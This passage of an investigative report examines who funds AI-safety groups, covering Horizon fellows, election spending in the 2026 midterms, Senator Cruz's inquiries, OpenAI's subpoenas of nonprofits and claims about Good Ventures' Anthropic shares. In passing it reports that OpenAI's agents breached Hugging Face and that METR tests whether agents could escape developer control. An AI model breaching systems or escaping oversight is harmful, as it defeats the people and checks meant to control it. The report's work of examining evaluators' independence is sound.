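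Private foundations must disclose much more. Their donors are public, according to IRS guidance on foundations, and their returns list the grants they make. So Good Ventures, the part of the network closest to Moskovitz and Tuna, has the most informative tax return.

### Other people's fellows

Mike Levine and Remco Zwetsloot defended Horizon by comparing it with TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). These programmes can leave the same gap in the Senate's records. In December 2023, two months after its first article about Horizon, Politico reported that technology companies were paying for AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS. Stretton had described an earlier case, which he considered a minor misrepresentation, in which a fellow's paperwork named the AAAS as the source of pay, although the money came from IEEE-USA, a group that promotes engineers'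 interests.

The Senate's conflict-of-interest rule fits Horizon's foundation money badly, but it fits an AI developer paying for an aide who works on AI legislation much better. The AAAS might reply that it stands between the companies and the fellows. Horizon says it stands between its donors and its fellows too, so anyone who accepts this defence from one should at least consider it from the other. The two cases differ because the AAAS was running fellowships long before anyone worried about AI legislation, while Horizon's fellowship began inside its main funder.

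Impala, another site that compiles nonprofits' tax data, lists Horizon's own gifts to TechCongress and the AAAS in the same amounts as Cause IQ does. Both sites apparently take their figures from Horizon's returns, so their agreement is good evidence that Horizon reported the gifts but not independent evidence of what happened to the money. Impala gives no purpose for either gift. If the AAAS spent some of Horizon's money on a Senate fellow, the Senate form may have named only the AAAS, which is two steps away from Good Ventures.

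Eric Schmidt's indirect payments to staff of the White House science office involved closer commercial interests. More than one person received them, according to Winters, and the office's lawyers urged another person to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt's philanthropy. Schmidt then had a substantial investment in Rebellion Defense, which was building AI to sell to the military. He had also chaired the federal commission on AI and national security, and the government had withheld all 38 pages of his conflict-of-interest disclosure from people who requested it. Moskovitz had also invested in an AI company, but Open Philanthropy named its first fellows and their hosts on its website in 2022. Politico reported on Schmidt that same year.

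POGO's own practice sets a more demanding standard. For each fellow in the congressional fellowship it ran in 2018 and 2019, it published the stipend, the length of the placement and the supervising office. POGO barred its fellows from work that would benefit it and limited its conversations with them to employment matters. Horizon publishes biographies of its fellows and offers them career advice and occasional check-ins. It could start publishing similar stipend reports immediately, and adding the names of its largest donors would make them more informative than the Senate's form.

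### A think tank that lists its donors

An aide searching funders' databases to find out who supports a think tank has to guess the funder first. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, publishes its own list of every active contribution of $10,000 or more, with the amount, the dates and the department that receives it, and updates the list monthly. The list includes gifts for 501(c)(4) work, whose donors the centre could legally keep private.

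The list still leaves out some names. One 2026 version has seven entries marked "Anonymous", the largest for $1.5 million. Together they total about $3.2 million, or 16% of the $19.9 million listed. The centre says it knows who these donors are and that they asked not to be named. Readers therefore can't check them for conflicts of interest, as the centre's staff can.

A further $4.3 million came from three charities with donor-advised funds: Fidelity Charitable, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. With the anonymous gifts, this means that readers cannot identify the original donor of about 37% of the money on one of the more open lists in Washington. (Many of the gifts run over several years, so the total is not the centre's annual budget.)

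Coefficient's databases include grants that it recommends from donor-advised funds, so they can fill in some of what a list like Niskanen's leaves out. A think tank's list can show how much one funder's grant matters relative to everyone else's, which no funder's database does. If a think tank that took Coefficient's money published such a list, readers could check the list and the databases against each other.

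### Who paid for the 2026 election ads?

Political spending on AI grew sharply before the 2026 midterms. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for stricter election law, counts both Anthropic's and OpenAI's money as industry money, though the companies' leaders backed opposite sides.

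The main group opposed to strict regulation was Leading the Future, a super PAC. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses FEC records to list $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna.

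Because the donors' names were public, others could hold them to account. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving. It is unclear whether Brockman's donation was part of the $25 million on Gage's list or an additional gift.

Leading the Future also works with an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which wrote a questionnaire to find out candidates' views on AI policy, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so the sources of some industry-side money are hidden too.

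The main organisation on the safety side, Public First Action, is itself a 501(c)(4). In June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, and a source told Axios that Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Other donors had therefore given at least $60 million, and the group had no general duty to name them. By November Anthropic's contribution had reached $40 million, according to a Politico report that Gage cites. The three PACs tied to Public First Action must name their donors, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers. But when a nonprofit gives to a PAC, the PAC reports the nonprofit's name and not the nonprofit's donors.

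A 501(c)(4) that buys its own election ads must disclose some donors. In 2020 an appeals court upheld a ruling that struck down an FEC regulation requiring these groups to name only people who gave towards a particular ad. The court read the law as requiring them to name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year to influence elections, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020).

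This still leaves groups considerable room to keep donors' names private. The duty applies only to ads that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a candidate, and groups have argued that donors who made unrestricted gifts did not expect to be named. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* notes that a group can also switch to other kinds of communication.

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, three days after the election, according to Gage. Industry-side groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change these totals. The industry figure is lower than the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin reported in October for Leading the Future's network, presumably because the two counts cover different things.

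Some of the larger total isn't safety money in the sense that Open Philanthropy's critics mean. The total includes Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and Tomorrow Together, which Democratic campaign veterans lead. Gage calls these groups populists because they care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe.

Even if all $44.4 million had come from Public First Action, at least $35 million of the money it had announced by June would not be counted. Some of that may be unspent, and some may have paid for lobbying or for ads that avoid telling people how to vote. Gage's summary of the group's backers does not mention Moskovitz or Coefficient. If Coefficient's Action Fund had contributed, its tax return would eventually list the grant, but a personal gift from anyone might never become public.

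Advertising outside elections is even harder to follow. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. A video normally needs no FEC or lobbying report if it doesn't mention a candidate or address an official. Viewers may learn that ControlAI paid for the episode, but they would have to ask the group who funds it.

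### The double-standard defence

Horizon's defenders say critics single it out for something many other organisations do, often less openly. They have a point about secrecy. Open Philanthropy put its fellows' names and the size of its grant online, while the companies behind the AAAS fellows did not have to appear in the Senate's files. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's description of the arrangement as "all kind of hidden" therefore fits Horizon less well than it fits some of its rivals. Reporters can research an open funder using public information but may need a leak to write about a closed one, so the number of articles about Open Philanthropy is a poor measure of its relative influence.

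The defence is much weaker as a complaint about Politico, which reported on Schmidt's payments before it wrote about Horizon, on the AAAS fellows soon afterwards, and on the IBM and Meta lobbying campaign the following year. Politico, which broke the Horizon story, mostly didn't apply a double standard, though politicians who later quoted only that story may have done so.

Other funders' conduct also has no bearing on most of the original complaints. If a senator's staff don't know who ultimately pays an aide, a second aide with an unknown backer makes the problem worse. Horizon's early preference for applicants who shared its funder's priorities would have the same effect on the debate whether or not Microsoft was also paying for fellows. To answer Deborah Raji's worry about the agenda, a defender would need to show that the various funders give conflicting advice that roughly balances out.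 That may be true, but comparing their disclosures won't establish it.

A rule aimed only at Horizon would be unfair, and would encourage donors to use programmes that attract less attention. Stretton's proposals would apply to everyone. He wanted the House to adopt the Senate's forms, both chambers to put them online, and former fellows to wait a year before lobbying the offices where they had worked. But if the forms still recorded only the immediate payer, they would mostly list "Horizon" and "AAAS". Congress would also need to ask sponsors where their money comes from, which would reveal funding from both Good Ventures and the technology companies.

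In the midterms, Andreessen's and Horowitz's $25 million gifts to Leading the Future are easy to look up, while the sources of most of Public First Action's first $80 million are not. Judging funders by how much they disclose would therefore favor Leading the Future, but few people who worry about AI risk would trust its policy advice more for that reason.

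## How did Congress, the Trump administration and OpenAI use the funding records?

Politicians who attacked the network took most of their facts about it from news reports. Senator Ted Cruz cited Open Philanthropy's grant pages in a single footnote of his letter to RAND, and by September 2026 Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism while hardly mentioning grants. OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand full donor lists, which no public database held, from nonprofits that had criticised it. Encode, one of the best known of these nonprofits, refused.

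### RAND and the standards agency

The first official inquiry, a letter dated 14 December 2023, concerned science more than money. Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order and planned to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, among the signers. The signers warned that the field was immature and that experts had "significant disagreement" about how to define or measure safety, according to a WIRED report reposted by AIPressRoom.

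The members did not name the groups that were to receive the money. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of them, and a committee spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it. Politico's sources were an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, whose employer may have had its own views on who should set safety standards. The letter itself also suggested that the members had RAND in mind, since one footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biosafety as a troubling example of research that had failed peer review. RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, accused the committee of misrepresentation.

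Politico connected the planned award to the more than $15 million RAND had received from Open Philanthropy that year. The grants might explain why RAND was working on the subject, but they had little bearing on whether the work was good enough for NIST to fund.

NIST said it would reply "through the appropriate channels". On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, though WIRED could not tell whether the letter had prompted this.

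### Cruz and the borrowed staff

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began a more hostile inquiry in July 2024. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Biden's order had told agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI. The agencies had met all the early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz suspected that they had borrowed the rest of the staff they needed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

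In his letter to the NSF, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that Moskovitz "is paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The footnote cites a March 2024 New York Post story whose headline described effective altruists "secretly placing followers" in the White House. Cruz cited Politico's October 2023 article for the fear that fellows were serving their funders. He cited no grant page or tax return for either point, and he didn't mention Horizon, which actually employs its fellows.

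Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping federal policy from the inside. His two examples were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. Both are rich men with investments in technology, but the letter offers no evidence that either was acting for an AI company when he funded these posts.

Cruz asked the NSF to list everyone working there under the Act or a similar scheme, with their title, office and duties, and to supply their written agreements. This was sensible, since agencies no longer send the agreements to the government's personnel office. But he did not ask who funded the organisations that lent the staff, and an agreement with a university or nonprofit would probably name that organisation but not its donors. The request was also very broad, because the NSF wanted money to help support 1,630 such positions, most of them presumably for academics with no link to Moskovitz.

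### The letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. He accused RAND of playing an outsized role in Biden's order, of having personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and of helping the administration censor social media. Six of the letter's 32 footnotes cite Brendan Bordelon's reporting for Politico, and one of those six also cites two Open Philanthropy grant pages.

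| Cruz's claim | What he cited | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts | Politico | RAND described its work as initial recommendations |
| The order includes all six recommendations that a RAND official made to Congress | The official's testimony and the order | Anyone can compare the two, but Cruz did not match them point by point |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | Politico | Wrong: most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna |
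| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risk in 2023 | Politico and two grant pages | The two grants add up to exactly this sum |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | Horizon's website | The Washington Examiner later wrote that he had once sat on its *advisory* board |
| RAND researched misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security | Federal contract records | Two contracts support this |

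The $16 million is the only figure in the letter that depends on the funder's own records. The footnote lists 21 June 2024 as the last access date for the two pages. The same search could have found the biosecurity gift that Politico had already reported, and including it would have nearly doubled the total.

The mistake about the "charitable arm" weakens Cruz's argument more. He needed a financial link between RAND and the companies he thought would benefit from the order, and he treated Open Philanthropy as that link. Open Philanthropy did have ties to both companies, including its $30 million grant to OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy paid that money to the company. Cruz also cited personal ties. Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps govern Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, who held an adjunct post at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. These ties are stronger evidence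 of a possible conflict of interest than the grants, and Cruz took them from the companies' own announcements and a Reuters report.

The comparison with the testimony is probably his best evidence of influence. Jeff Alstott of RAND gave his six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. A close match would be consistent with the reports that RAND helped write the order, but also with the simpler explanation that the same few ideas were circulating in Washington that autumn. Neither explanation depends on who was paying Alstott.

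Much of the rest concerned speech. Cruz argued that the order would let officials decide what AI systems could tell Americans, and he presented RAND's contracts on misinformation as practice for this. The charge was new, because the critics in Politico's reporting had feared that the network would distract Congress from misinformation, while Cruz objected that RAND took it too seriously.

He gave RAND two weeks to answer five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists:

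1. an account of RAND's part in the order;
2. the names of staff who had worked on it, had recently come from government, or had received pay from another organisation for their work at RAND;
3. all federal grants and contracts since January 2021 that concerned misinformation or AI;
4. a list of meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023;
5. every document and piece of research that RAND had given the government since January 2021.

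The fifth request would have been enormous for RAND, which mainly does research for the government. The second would have identified any Horizon fellows there. None of the requests covered RAND's private grants, perhaps because Cruz could already read about the largest ones online.

RAND does not appear to have answered publicly. Cruz was in the minority and could not compel a reply on his own. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason to pursue the matter.

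In November 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, FedScoop reported. The Act requires some foreign organisations involved in American politics to disclose their activities. He was therefore asking about a legal duty to disclose, whereas his complaints about RAND and the fellows mostly concerned arrangements that the law allowed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) shows that he was also worried about European influence more generally, including an agreement between the US and UK on testing AI models.

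### Two reports in the Washington Examiner

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, returned to the subject in November 2025 with a long report on Horizon's placements. Its most interesting case involved the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. While Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate later added it to its annual defence bill.

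The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and got no answer. Horizon said that the host organisation entirely determines a fellow's work. Banks's politics are an obvious explanation for the bill, since many Republicans want to keep advanced chips from China. Warren, who had no Horizon fellow in this account, endorsed the same concerns about Nvidia. Still, Banks's office could easily have said that its fellow was not involved.

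The Examiner also gave the known figures for Horizon's funding, which showed who had backed the fellowship, but it did not establish what the fellow did for Banks. Politico's reporting on Richard Blumenthal's office two years earlier had the same gap.

For its April 2026 report, the Examiner obtained government documents through the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher at CSET, to work on AI policy. Matheny had founded CSET, which was then getting nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan came to play an important role in the decision to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

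The documents also show that Georgetown University kept Buchanan on its payroll and that the federal government reimbursed it every month, the Washington Examiner reported. So taxpayers, not Moskovitz, covered his salary while he was in the White House. Cruz had asked the agencies for exactly this kind of agreement in 2024. In Buchanan's case, the agreement undermines the idea that a donor was buying a government post, but it doesn't weaken the narrower complaint that Matheny recruited from an institution he had founded, with a donor he knew well.

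Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed the law and ethics rules, and that he took orders only from Biden and senior White House officials. He also said Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The Examiner was cautious about causation, noting that donors often choose people who already agree with them, though this can still give rich people's preferences more weight in policy debates. Anthropic's letter is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because it came in 2025, well after Buchanan had helped design the controls.

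### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had much stronger legal tools than a senator in the minority. Elon Musk was suing to stop its conversion into a for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena nonprofits that opposed the conversion. By October, at least seven had said publicly that they had been subpoenaed, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They ranged from the large San Francisco Foundation to the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

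OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind the advocacy groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, and that she described her aim as "transparency". This sounds much like the complaint about Horizon, but people like David Skaggs had wanted Congress and the public to know who was paying. A subpoena would give the funders' names to a company that the groups were trying to regulate.

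The best-documented case is Encode, which had three full-time staff. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later posted the nine requests in OpenAI's subpoena, and *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduced them. OpenAI asked about money from Musk in the fourth request. In the fifth, it asked for all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution, much the same details as Open Philanthropy's database gives for its grants. In the seventh, it asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived.

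Kwon defended the requests by saying that Encode had joined a lawsuit and so had to expect questions. He also said that its funding was not "fully disclosed" and that it seemed odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He added that lawyers normally start with wide requests and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He was right that Encode's donors were not all public, though the law did not require them to be. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking about every other donor or requesting Encode's messages about a state bill.

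Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it. Encode formally refused to hand over documents and heard nothing more, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. He added that OpenAI could have looked up his tax return, which showed income of less than $75,000 for the year. The return would not have named his donors, but it made a secret billionaire donor look unlikely.

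In another case OpenAI did use a public record but misread it. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible link to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI wanted. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any part Meta played. In October, Kwon wrote that discovery was closed and most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

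OpenAI seems to have learned little about Encode's donors, but the subpoenas still caused problems for nonprofits. Calvin thought Encode had saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars by finding lawyers who worked for free. Several insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one said this was because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might suit a fight between large companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

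The episode gives small groups a reason to keep their donors private, or at least not to volunteer donors' names to an opponent. It also gives them a reason to publish those names early, since Kwon used the gap in Encode's disclosures to justify the subpoena. Full disclosure would have removed that argument, but probably not OpenAI's interest in the emails about SB 53.

### From a funding map to an attack on a philosophy

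David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used funding data more than anyone else in the administration. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires and the groups they paid for. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor and presumably the easiest to trace, since it published most of its grants.

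Sacks's evidence that the money had worked was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries' politics and media are so different that this gap cannot show what a group of American donors achieved. The $1 billion also covered efforts to study or reduce the risk, and technical research does not do much to change public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concerns. If so, the donors had either failed to spread their message or had a different goal.

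By September 2026 the administration had shifted its argument from money to ideology. After several AI leaders called for slower development, Trump called fears about AI a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

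These statements were about loyalty and competition with China, so a funding record can neither support nor refute them. Sacks still talked about linked organisations pushing for regulation, but in Scribner's account the reporter, not Sacks, brought up Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. An official who wanted to argue about conflicts of interest could have used more relevant material. That same month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, depended on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Other reports covered groups with links to Anthropic.

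The campaign had no obvious success with the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The article appeared only about nine days after the Pentagon's post, and warnings from Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been in the news at the same time, so the poll cannot show that the attacks backfired. Still, the result does not fit easily with Adelstein's point from the year before. Most Americans now took the billionaires' main worry at least somewhat seriously. Sacks could read this as proof that the propaganda had worked, while his opponents could attribute it to what people had seen AI do.

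## Do the funded groups have a financial stake in Anthropic?

In September 2026, while the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism as an ideology, other critics again focused on funding, arguing that Good Ventures owns billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares and that the groups it supports therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. The holding is probably real and very large. But METR, the nonprofit evaluator these critics focus on, doesn't name Good Ventures among its funders, and it is doubtful that the rules safety groups want would make Anthropic more valuable. The charge fits the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to cover AI, better than METR.

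### From a grant to a shareholding

Moskovitz's first links were to OpenAI. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. By 2023, OpenAI and Asana also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz's links to Anthropic began in 2021, when he took part in a $124 million investment in the new company.

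| Date | Tie | Who had a financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Altman leads an investment in Asana | Altman and his fellow investors, in Asana |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million | Nobody at the funder: the grant bought no equity |
| 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic | Moskovitz |
| 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy is one of Anthropic's four directors | Nobody, according to the funder |
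| 2023 | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Amodei, as a co-founder |
| 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic's staff | Karnofsky, as an employee |
| 2025 | Moskovitz gives his Anthropic stake to his charity | The charity |

Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. Joe Carlsmith, who had researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025. Karnofsky's marriage is the tie that most resembles an ordinary conflict of interest, because it gave the household of one of the funder's senior staff a direct interest in Anthropic's success.

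Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety of powerful AI. The Washington Examiner reported that he gave the shares away in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By then they were reportedly worth about $500 million. He had already pledged in 2023 to put any returns into philanthropy, so the main change was that a charity now owned the shares outright.

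Good Ventures also appears to have a tie to Anthropic through its board. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, lists Divesh Makan as an unpaid director in every year from 2015 to 2024. Makan is also a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ, and spoke for the firm when it led Anthropic's 2025 funding round, according to an announcement posted by Goldman Sachs. ICONIQ also co-led the May 2026 round, according to GIC (2026), another investor. Coefficient's staff choose the AI grants, and there is no sign that Makan has influenced them. But if he is still on the board, one of the foundation's directors has a professional interest in the value of Anthropic shares, which the foundation probably holds.

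### The argument of September 2026

Parts of the charge were in circulation by the middle of the year. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter, called Moskovitz a major shareholder in a company that wanted a "regulatory moat", and objected that his money also paid for journalists. On 14 September Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), put the whole argument together. He called it an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

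1. Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, which is most of its portfolio.
2. Good Ventures is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as an outside evaluator, and the Tarbell Center.
3. These groups would lose funding if Anthropic failed and gain funding if it grew, so nobody should trust them to assess it.
4. Their warnings promote Anthropic's models and build support for rules that favour it. The shares rise, the foundation has more to give, and the warnings get louder.

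Three days later the Washington Examiner published a news story by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. On 21 September the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which called METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. Its case was mostly about ideology and government, not Anthropic's shares. It objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets over half its money from the federal government.

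Stan published the most careful version of the argument on 4 September, ten days before Bass's post. He wrote that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on how investors valued those companies. This could be true even if nobody lied or wanted a higher share price, and it is much harder to dismiss than Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

### Is the holding worth $7.7 billion?

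Bass wrote that the stake was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Anthropic's valuation was about $61 billion in mid-2025, according to TBPN Digest, a website that tracks technology deals and interviews. By June 2026 it was $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If the stake had kept pace with the company, it would have grown to:

$500 million × 965 ÷ 61 ≈ $7.9 billion

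This is a little too high, because a company that raises money usually issues new shares, and each existing holder then owns a smaller fraction of it. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and then $65 billion at the $965 billion valuation. Allowing for those two rounds gives:

$7.9 billion × (1 − 30/380) × (1 − 65/965) ≈ $6.8 billion

Other share issues would reduce the figure further. It would also be much lower if the $500 million estimate were based on a later valuation above $61 billion.

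The foundation's filings neither confirm nor refute the figure. The latest return on ProPublica covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and shows net assets of $7.76 billion for the whole foundation. That is close to Bass's "more than $7.7 billion", so he may have mistaken the foundation's total net assets for its Anthropic holding. But his account of how the stake grew suggests that he scaled up the $500 million, in which case the match is a coincidence.

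A newer tax return could settle the matter, since foundations have to list their investments. Siviq's *Cari Tuna*, a page that indexes tax filings by person, has two Good Ventures returns marked 2024, and one of them may cover the year to June 2025. That return would give the shares' value only at the end of June 2025. It might not list them at all, because the Washington Examiner said only that they went to Moskovitz's "charity", which could be an entity other than Good Ventures.

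Bass's claim that the stake makes up most of the portfolio was probably premature. If Good Ventures' other assets stayed near their 2024 level of $7.9 billion, a $6.8 billion stake would have been about 46% of the total. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same shares would be worth about $10.5 billion, or 57%. Bass had no filing to prove his figure, but the amount is believable.

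### Who pays METR?

METR, which tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, lists its main supporters on its website. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. METR's first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that also supported related work at RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

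The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others". Some of the named funders also pool money from many donors, so Moskovitz's money could reach METR indirectly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality policy covers funding, though some of that information is public. Still, Bass's argument requires METR to depend so heavily on Good Ventures that it would be seriously harmed if Good Ventures grew poorer, and the public list doesn't support that.

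METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier policy, as described by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, allowed gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The current ban doesn't mention the companies' investors. Jane Street invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, so METR's donors from that firm may have an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price.

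METR does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. More importantly, it can't do much of its work without the companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected the study's design. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit option". An evaluator has a reason to be tactful toward a company that can shut it out, regardless of who owns the company's shares. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would reduce this dependence, but Foundation for Freedom Online treats such proposals as part of the problem.

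Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. It refuses other grants from them, accepts no fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. Companies pay their auditors in roughly the same way. This makes Apollo dependent on its customers, while METR depends on donors, and neither arrangement removes every conflict.

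METR's published work gives some evidence of independence. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, beginning with one in October 2025, according to METR's list of publications. A year later it was questioning the company's methods, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes. Bass is right, though, that people move around within a small community. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

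Bass would have had a better example in Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient's money, than in METR. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate its agents' breach of the software company Hugging Face, even though Redwood's main funder probably has a large financial interest in OpenAI's closest rival. OpenAI may have thought the conflict was unimportant, or there may have been few other groups that could do the work.

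### Tarbell and the newsrooms

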